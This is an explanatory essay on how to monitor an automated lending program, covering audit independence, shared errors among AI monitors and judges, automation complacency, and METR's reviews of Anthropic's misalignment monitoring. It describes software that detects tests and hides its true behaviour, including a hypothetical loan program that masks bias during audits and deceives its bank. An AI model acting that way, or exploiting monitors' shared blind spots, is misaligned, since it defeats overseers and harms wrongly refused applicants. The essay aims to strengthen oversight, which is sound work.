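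Confidentiality matters most after an alarm. If the provider reports a ratio of 0.75 only to the bank and the bank does nothing, neither the applicants nor a regulator will find out, and the bank can still say publicly that an independent company monitors its lending. HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read ORCAA's report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. A bank gets a similar advantage if it can publish good quarterly results and withhold bad ones. The provider could have a right to publish the ratio, the method and the bank's response while still protecting applicants' privacy and the developer's secrets.

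The bank can dismiss a provider for reporting bad news without saying so, by giving three months' notice and citing the budget. Brundage and colleagues describe a related pressure on evaluators of advanced AI, who need good relations with a developer to get access to its next model. A contract that the bank could never end would carry a different risk, that the provider becomes lenient over time. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before. A single fixed term, with early dismissal only for bad work, might deal with both problems, although each new provider would have to learn the bank's data from scratch. Evidence from financial auditing is mixed on whether compulsory rotation helps.

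Improving one condition alone may achieve little. Full access does not help applicants if the provider is afraid to use it, and a right to publish has little value if the bank chooses the data. Someone also has to check the same facts again to tell whether an unfavorable finding is accurate or the result of poor work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these conditions comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

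Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollution in water and air, and report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar anyone who filed false reports. But many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

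The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. It randomly assigned 240 of them to stay under the old system and 233 to a new one that differed in four ways.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
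- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. They found that auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles, where auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would appear legal but not suspiciously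 low, compared with only 19% of the repeated readings.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from roughly 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more violations where the new terms applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The terms of the job apparently mattered more than the auditor's character, which should worry a bank that relies on its monitor provider's reputation.

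The new system also led plants to pollute less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall fall was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to gain from cleaning up. The estimate depends somewhat on a few plants with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers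 give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the repeated readings or the accuracy bonus. There is some weaker evidence that the bonus helped, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But no randomly chosen group went without the bonus, so something else may have changed at the same time. The flat fee was also nearly double the old price, which gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

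Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support one another. Repeated readings do little if a plant can still hire a lenient auditor next year, and random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the work. *Outsider Oversight* therefore overstates the result when it cites the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them. The trial is evidence for the whole combination, so a bank that only moved its monitor's fee into a central fund could not count on an 80% improvement.

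The regulator changed its rules in response to the study. In January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

A monitor's results would be easier to check for loans than for chimneys. Pollution changes from day to day, so two readings may differ even if both are accurate, whereas a second company can recalculate an approval ratio from exactly the same records. But Gujarat had a law that required audits, a good supply of certified firms, and a regulator that had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. If the bank hires a monitor voluntarily, nobody assigns the monitor at random, and there may be nobody to punish the bank for what the monitor finds.

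### Whether a device solves the problem

China's air pollution monitors offer a test of whether automatic monitoring would have avoided the problem in Gujarat, where people took the readings and wrote the reports. China's central government judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, and relied on the cities for the pollution figures. It then began to automate the monitoring stations.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared pollution figures from just before and just after each city switched to automated monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Installing new equipment does not make the air dirtier, so the jump is a good measure of how far the earlier figures had understated pollution. The study covered 654 stations in 123 cities. According to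 the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the cities, although the rise was statistically significant in only 33. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the earlier figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

Automation helped, but it did not end the doubts. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under Report Air Pollution in China* describes a later comparison between local stations in five large cities and monitors that US diplomatic missions ran nearby. Between January 2015 and June 2017, the local stations tended to report lower fine-particle levels than the American monitors when the air was especially bad. The comparison cannot show who or what caused the difference. One known concern was that local governments sprayed water near the stations. Spraying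 can clean the air around a sensor, so that even accurate readings misrepresent the air in the rest of the city.

In 2016 the central government took control of the data away from the cities and gave it to third-party operators. The government evidently thought that who ran the machines still mattered after they became automatic. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper on the change, notes that little is known about whether and how such ostensibly independent watchdogs can be compromised.

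Automation removes the chance for someone to change the result by hand, but the bank can still affect what the monitor measures, as in the case of spraying water. If branch staff talk unpromising customers out of applying, the program never refuses them, and the approval ratio improves. The monitor would still calculate the ratio correctly from the applications it received.

Volkswagen went further and built the deception into its cars, using the "defeat device" that Rahwan cited. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard in normal driving. The violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's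 *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists what the software used to detect a test. It tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which closely matched the conditions of the official test.

Yacobucci's (2015) briefing for the US Congress, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the defeat-device software in nearly half a million vehicles. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says the affected four-cylinder cars were from model years 2009 to 2015, so the deception lasted for years.

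A more independent tester would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the company did not need to influence the tester or falsify a reading. Its software recognised when the car was being tested and lowered emissions during the test, so the readings were accurate. A loan program could, in principle, do the same. If an auditing program submits 5,000 pairs of nearly identical applications in an hour, the loan program could easily recognise the burst and ignore applicants' neighbourhoods until it ended. The developer might build this in without the bank's knowledge, deceiving the bank as well.

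Auditors can make tests harder to game by making them hard to recognise, for instance by spreading them over months and mixing them with real applications. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence what auditors do. Surprise helps with human inspections too. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods. Even the Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day.

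If a monitor compares the bank's real decisions, there is no test for the program to detect. But the monitor needs complete records of those decisions, so it still matters who controls access to them.

### Proposals for an auditing profession

Most proposals for AI auditing borrow from older professions. *Outsider Oversight* compares 13 existing audit schemes in fields from organic food to nursing homes. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, reports what people in the field wanted, based on a survey of 152 people, 56 of whom had worked on an AI audit, and interviews with leading practitioners.

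Accreditation is the most familiar proposal. An accredited auditor has shown a professional body that it is competent, and can lose its status for bad work. *Outsider Oversight* compares audit schemes, and every one that lets the audited business choose and pay a third-party auditor requires the auditor to be accredited. The paper favours accreditation over a government licence, mainly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of auditors. Practitioners were unenthusiastic, and 75 survey respondents ranked accreditation last among their priorities for regulation. One worry is that it would shut out journalists and community groups, who have found some of the worst failures. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend formal evaluation of auditors and say that accreditation deserves consideration. Accreditation would help the bank avoid an incompetent provider, but it protects only weakly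 against a conflict of interest, since the auditors in Gujarat all had certificates.

The case for guaranteed access is stronger. No in-house auditors in the survey said they lacked access to the data or technical parts of the system they needed, while 58% of hired outside auditors and 50% of auditors with no contract did. The groups had only 12, 16 and 11 respondents, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is large. *Outsider Oversight* calls lack of access the most significant weakness of current AI auditing. It answers the usual objection about trade secrets by citing the US government's tests of face recognition, where companies run their models through an interface so that testers get answers without seeing the model itself. The bank's developer could offer a similar interface for test applications.

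*Outsider Oversight* also proposes a board to oversee the auditors themselves, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US created that board after the accounting scandal at Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from the company. A board for AI could decide how often businesses must change auditors, forbid auditors to sell other services to the businesses they audit, and discipline those who break the rules. The paper also describes advantages of having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay it. Among survey respondents, 73% preferred several agencies, each covering its own field, to one central regulator for AI audits. Under that arrangement, the bank's monitor provider would probably answer to a financial regulator that already understands lending.

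Of the audit practitioners surveyed, 82% thought the law should require disclosure of audit results, either in full or as a summary of key figures. But of 43 auditors asked for a link to their process, seven gave a link to any documentation and four to actual results. Many blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, said she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me."

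There is a good argument for legally requiring every provider to publish its audits. If only one provider insists on publishing, a bank can hire a more discreet competitor, but if all of them have to publish, switching providers gains the bank nothing. *Outsider Oversight* suggests a registry where anyone, or only people with a good reason, could look up a summary of an audit. The full report could stay confidential to protect the developer's secrets.

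Publishing a finding may not lead to any change. In the survey, 65% of auditors said the businesses they audited would not commit to fixing the problems the auditors found, and 80% had recommended changes that were never made. In Gujarat, honest reports led plants to pollute less because the regulator that received the reports could impose real penalties.

### Third-party assurance in 2026

Official support for outside checking has grown. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya and the US. Developers are more guarded. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate"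 and describes them as a complement to the companies' own.

Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposals on independence. They do not accept a company's internal audit department as independent, however separate it is from the product teams. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait for a period first. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations formed in December 2025, has already issued a standard with some similar rules. It bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a client.

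The shortage of experts makes strict independence rules hard to apply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. They suggest that a company's recent employee could work on a narrow technical part of its audit without leading it. They also concede that the usual limit on income from one client, 10% or 15% of the total, may be too low for an industry with so few clients. A monitor provider that serves many ordinary banks should find that limit easier to meet.

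Nobody has settled who should pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, large business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of money. They find too little evidence to recommend any of them but want progress by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. As with Gujarat's central pool, no auditor would depend on the company it was auditing. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so the auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole unless someone else chose them.

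*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) focuses less on conflicts of interest than on giving assessors a workable method. It distinguishes auditing, which looks mainly for faults in a finished system's results, from assurance, which also examines how people built and run the system, starts earlier, and aims to improve it. At the bank, an assurance professional would interview the managers who chose the loan program, the staff who use it and some of the people it affects, then grade each stage against a list of good practices. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that labels business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results suggest that the method is usable and finds problems, but they don't show whether outsiders report problems more honestly.

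Their definition of a third party is also broad. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so the bank's own audit department might qualify. The bank could then truthfully advertise its own employees' checks as "third-party assurance". Applicants who see this phrase should ask who employs the third party.

### When a monitor close to the bank is good enough

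There is a serious case for a monitor that the bank hires or even runs itself. Insiders get better access, as the survey shows, and know what the data mean. Outside researchers who worked with Facebook complained of delays, incomplete data and no clear guide to what the fields meant. *Outsider Oversight* also cites research on auditing generally in which audits improved with the team's knowledge of the particular client. An in-house monitor may also find a fault early enough for the bank to fix it before it harms anyone.

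It may also be cheaper, but the saving can be misleading. The old audits in Gujarat cost about half as much as the new ones, partly because the auditors skipped some of the work. Knowledge of a system can also narrow what people look for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers' testing teams look for failures they can imagine from their own position, and so miss how a child or an impaired older person would use the product. Loan officers who have never been refused credit may miss problems for a similar reason.

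Whether these advantages outweigh the conflict of interest depends largely on who bears the loss when the monitor misses an error. If the program approves people who cannot repay, the bank loses money, so it has good reason to want accurate warnings, and its own monitor should work well. If the program wrongly refuses people, the applicants bear most of the loss, and an accurate warning may mainly give the bank evidence it would rather not have. The bank's own monitor is therefore least trustworthy on wrongful refusals, where applicants most need it. Liz O'Sullivan, who runs an auditing company, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate.

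What the bank does with the results also matters. If it uses them only to find and repair faults, a knowledgeable monitor close to the bank may well be a better choice than an outsider with poor access. But if the bank offers the results to a regulator, a court or the public as proof that its lending is fair, those people need a reason to believe the results beyond the bank's word.

The bank could try to get both benefits by having its hired monitor check every decision and a body that the bank did not choose recheck a random fifth of the findings without warning. The second body would work from the original records and, ideally, use methods that do not share the first monitor's errors. This arrangement would keep most of the hired monitor's knowledge at a modest extra cost. The Gujarat experiment gives the idea some support, but it combined rechecking with random assignment and independent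 pay, so it cannot show that rechecking would be enough while the bank still chose and paid its monitor.

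## What an added layer does to errors, and who checks the checker

A second company that rechecks the hired monitor's work should find some of the wrongful refusals the monitor missed. How many it finds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes and how carefully the bank's staff keep looking once they know machines are checking too. The bank's figures in this section are hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any program that makes many decisions and gets a few wrong.

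### One monitor

Suppose the loan program makes 100,000 decisions a month, and 1,000 of them wrongly refuse people who qualify. The monitor examines each decision separately, because an approval ratio cannot show which refusals were wrong. It flags 90% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct decisions.

It therefore catches 900 wrongful decisions and misses 100. It also flags 2% of the 99,000 proper decisions, which adds 1,980 false alarms. Only 900 of its 2,880 alarms, or 31%, are real. If the bank's staff need 15 minutes to review each alarm, the reviews take 720 hours a month, or full-time work for about five people.

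The figure is only 31% because proper decisions outnumber wrongful ones by 99 to 1, so the 2% of proper decisions that the monitor wrongly flags outnumber the wrongful decisions it catches. The figure would fall further if the loan program made fewer wrongful decisions. If only 100 decisions a month were wrongful, the same monitor would catch 90 of them and raise 1,998 false alarms, or about 22 for every real one.

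The bank could lower the monitor's threshold to catch more. If the monitor then flagged 95% of wrongful decisions and 5% of proper ones, it would catch 50 more wrongful refusals, but the total number of alarms would rise to 5,900 and the reviews would take 1,475 hours. Each of those 50 extra catches would take about 15 hours of staff time, compared with 48 minutes for each of the original 900. The applicants would probably think this worthwhile, but the bank would pay for the staff time.

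All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every real alarm. If they wrongly dismiss one in five, another 180 wrongful refusals go uncorrected, raising the total from 100 to 280.

### A second monitor

Now suppose the bank adds another monitor with the same rates, and sends a decision to review if either monitor flags it. A wrongful decision gets through only if both miss it:

joint misses = the first monitor's misses × the chance that the second misses what the first missed

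If the monitors' errors are independent, that chance is the second monitor's ordinary miss rate, 10%, and only 10 wrongful decisions a month get through. But some wrongful refusals are harder to spot than others. An applicant's file may lack a record of her part-time wages, for example, so the refusal looks correct to any monitor that reads the file. If the second monitor misses 60% of what the first missed, 60 wrongful decisions get through. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, so testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem.

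| Arrangement | Wrongful decisions caught | Missed | False alarms | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 720 |
| Two, either can flag, independent errors | 990 | 10 | 3,920 | 1,228 |
| Two, either can flag, 60% overlap | 940 | 60 | 2,772 | 928 |
| Two, both must flag, independent errors | 810 | 190 | 40 | 212 |

The 60% row assumes that the monitors' false alarms overlap to the same degree. In the last row, the bank reviews a decision only when both monitors flag it. This rule saves a lot of work but leaves nearly twice as many wrongful refusals as one monitor would, so the bank could truthfully advertise two independent monitors while protecting applicants less than it did with one.

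The bank cannot find the overlap in its own records, because nobody has a list of the decisions that both monitors missed. Ecologists counting the fish in a lake have a similar problem. They mark and release one batch, catch another, and estimate the total from the share that is marked. The bank can do the same by multiplying the numbers that each monitor caught and dividing by the number that both caught. If the monitors' errors are independent, both catch 810 of the same decisions, and 900 × 900 ÷ 810 gives the correct total of 1,000. With the 60% overlap, both catch 860, and the estimate falls to 942. The monitors have found 940 between them, so the bank would conclude that about two wrongful refusals had escaped, when 60 had. The estimate is too low because shared blind spots make the monitors agree more often.

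A more reliable method is for people to review a random sample of the decisions that neither monitor flagged, using the applicants' original documents. This is slow because, even with one monitor, only about one unflagged decision in 970 is wrongful, so a reviewer would expect to find about one in every 1,000 checked. Planting errors is quicker. The bank could add 200 refusals that it knows are wrong to the nightly file, then count how many each monitor misses and how many both miss. However, the planted cases would cover only the kinds of error that somebody had already thought of.

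### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The best measurements of shared error come from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which companies increasingly use to check one another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they picked among the wrong answers at random. They agreed 60% of the time on average. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong answers, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% expected from random picks.

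This 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not comparable to the 60% in the bank example. The bank needs to know how often one monitor is wrong when the other is. A monitor can also only call a refusal "proper" or "wrongful", so two monitors that are both wrong must agree. The finding therefore gives the bank no number to use, but it does show that language models share misconceptions, which is a good reason not to assume that their errors are independent.

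The same researchers ran a test closer to lending, in which 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand and counted a model's difference from the human rating as its error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. Mistakes by the human raters may explain part of this correlation. If a rater misjudged a CV, every model that judged it correctly would seem to make the same error.

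Buying the monitors from different companies does not solve the problem of shared errors. In the collection of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more, and when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was more than 13 points higher. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A bank that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that fail on the same cases.

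*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, uses a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for accuracy and accounts for how much probability a model gives to each answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that it also found more similar mistakes among more capable models, and that it studied the bias of judge models towards models that resemble them. In their own test of such judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company.

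Shared errors also make an applicant less likely to get a better result elsewhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same vacancy, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom any competent screener would reject, so shared errors probably don't explain the whole gap. But when one bank's program wrongly refuses a borrower, the next bank's program may make the same error.

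*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of AI judges, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, whose title gives its main result. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *n* judgements all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent judgements. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44, this is about two. Adding more judges hardly helps, since at that correlation even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

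None of these experiments used a loan program, and the bank's monitors may not be language models. But monitors of any kind will share errors if they use the same faulty data. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) concludes that independent evidence matters more than the number of monitors. At the bank, a second monitor that reads applicants' payslips would probably catch more errors than two extra monitors that read the same nightly file.

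### When people relax

The bank's own staff also check for errors, and an automatic monitor can change how carefully they do it. Suppose that before the bank had a monitor, loan officers reviewed the program's refusals and caught half of the 1,000 wrongful ones each month, leaving 500. The bank then installs a fairly weak monitor that catches 40%, or 400. If the officers still caught half of the other 600, only 300 would remain. But if they look less carefully because they know the monitor is there, and catch only 20% of the 600, or 120, then 480 wrongful refusals remain, just 20 fewer than before the bank bought the monitor.

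If the officers' rate falls below about 17%, the applicants are worse off than before the bank bought the monitor. The rate may fall that far even if the officers work just as hard, because the monitor has removed the easier cases and the remaining 600 are harder to spot. A stronger monitor that catches 90% of errors would leave only 100 even if the officers stopped looking, but it would also give them more reason to stop.

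Psychologists call this automation complacency, and much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and occasionally failed. The volunteers soon became much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when its reliability varied. They noticed failures very well when watching the gauges was their only task. Loan officers who have other work to do are more like the volunteers who also had to fly the plane.

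An imperfect aid can be worse than none. In another simulated flight task, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people without a computer aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. People with the aid missed events that it did not point out, and they followed its recommendations when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. In lending, a reviewer would make the first error by letting an unflagged refusal stand without reading it, and the second by reversing a correct refusal because the monitor flagged it.

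Experience reduces the errors people make when automated advice is wrong, but does not eliminate them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%. In a review of the field, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent people from deferring to automated advice.

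Telling officers to stay alert will therefore not achieve much. The bank could instead give them flagged and unflagged refusals in one queue, without labels, so that they have to judge each case for themselves. This would take more hours. Because the unflagged cases would contain few errors, the bank might also plant some and measure how many the officers catch. The 50% and 20% in the example are guesses, and a bank that has never measured these rates does not know whether its monitor has helped.

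### Where checking could end

The bank's program can go wrong, and so can the monitor and whoever checks the monitor. If the possibility of error is enough reason to add a checker, the bank can never stop adding them.

For honest mistakes, the main problem is cost. If independent layers each catch 90% of errors, 1,000 errors fall to 100, then 10, then 1, and eventually another layer costs more than the errors it would prevent. If the layers share blind spots, that point comes sooner and more errors remain. A checker that would rather not find anything is a harder problem, because adding another reluctant checker above it may not help. Economists worked on this problem long before anyone proposed AI monitors.

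Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), describe two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to slacken. A third person can specialise in watching them, but may slacken too. Alchian and Demsetz would let the watcher keep whatever the business earns after paying everyone else. The watcher then loses money by slackening, so a second watcher is unnecessary.

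By this account, the bank should be the final checker in lending because it keeps the profit. But applicants bear most of the loss from wrongful refusals, so the bank has much less reason to watch for those than for bad loans.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) warns that a supervisor may collude with the worker being supervised. The supervisor has evidence that the owner lacks, and the worker will pay to keep it hidden. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor more to disclose the evidence than the worker would pay to hide it. In the bank's case, the monitor provider is the supervisor and the bank is the worker. If hiding a bad quarter is worth $2 million to the bank, somebody would have to pay the provider at least that much to reveal it.

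It is unclear who would pay the provider for disclosure. The applicants would gain from it, but they do not know one another and have no contract with the provider. A regulator could pay, but a provider that earns money by reporting problems has a reason to report more of them. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. A monitor provider can get the alarms it wants without forging evidence, by lowering its threshold.

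Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, took the old question *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* as the title of his prize lecture. One way to avoid an endless chain of guardians is to have them guard one another. The bank could hire two providers and have each recheck a sample of the other's work. Neither would need a third provider to check it, as long as each had something to gain by exposing the other. But if the same bank hires both, each may find it safer to be lenient and hope for the same in return. Even honest providers will confirm each other's mistakes if they share blind spots.

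In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis compare guardians to the supervisors, accountants and school principals who oversee other people's work. They expect those being overseen to be able to suggest or even demand changes in how the overseers work, but they give the final say to the people who hold the off-switch.

They give the off-switch to those who build and use the technology, so the chain of guardians would end with the developer and the bank, the businesses it was supposed to check. The bank's managers would also learn of a problem mostly from the monitor, and if the monitor misses it, they have no reason to use the switch. Switching off the loan program also stops the bank's lending, so managers will hesitate unless the evidence is very strong.

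Planted errors can partly check a monitor without another full layer of checkers. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman showed how an employer could secretly tell a worker to slacken now and then, and pay the supervisor for noticing. The supervisor cannot tell these tests from real slacking, and so has a reason to keep looking. A financial regulator could test the bank's monitor in the same way with made-up wrongful refusals. This takes much less work than rechecking everything, but it relies on the regulator to keep the tests secret and make them realistic.

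Refused applicants can also act as checkers. An applicant who sees the reason for a refusal may know at once that the bank has her income wrong, and she has a strong motive to complain. Her evidence comes from outside the bank's file, so it is more independent than that of most extra monitors. Someone who collected such complaints could also look for patterns in them.

### An outside review of Anthropic's monitoring

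METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, recently checked a company's own checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long assessment of the danger from the company's models. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and partly because its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

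The safeguards include several of the monitors that a bank might use. The report describes automated monitoring that examines the models' work inside the company afterwards, classifiers that block actions, and reviews of code changes. It also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Given the evidence that AI judges favour models like themselves, this review is weak support for a conclusion about Claude, though it may have caught some mistakes.

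Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

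METR had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have come away with too high an opinion of the monitoring. In the bank's case, this would be like publishing the monitor's 90% catch rate but withholding descriptions of the refusals it missed.

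Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report and did not test the monitoring, so they could judge the quality of the report's argument but could not count the violations the monitoring missed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. After comments from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified some points without altering its conclusions. Still, a company with a veto can block the most unfavorable reviews, so readers can infer little from one uncut review about any that may not have been published.

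METR's other reviews of Anthropic's work follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report's claim that a model automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of the model. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but it made the result look more reassuring, and Anthropic's own checks had missed it.

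In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anyone who checked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would find agreement each time and miss the faults METR found in the reasoning.

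For the November work, METR had much better access, including extensive non-public data, and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important to METR's findings. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative and quotes the company's explanation that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it contains.

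## Which kinds of responsibility can be handed over

Some wrongful refusals will get past a monitor, however carefully people check it. The bank may then say that responsibility has passed to the monitor's provider, which is true in only some senses of "responsibility".

### Five meanings of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several meanings of responsibility with a story about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lives and property lost. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, uses the story to explain what moral responsibility requires. The captain had the task of keeping the ship safe, and caused the wreck. Whether the captain also deserves blame depends on further facts, such as whether the drinking was a free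 choice or the result of severe clinical anxiety. The employer is liable, meaning the law requires it to pay even if it did nothing wrong. The victims' families may also demand an explanation from both, which is a matter of answerability.

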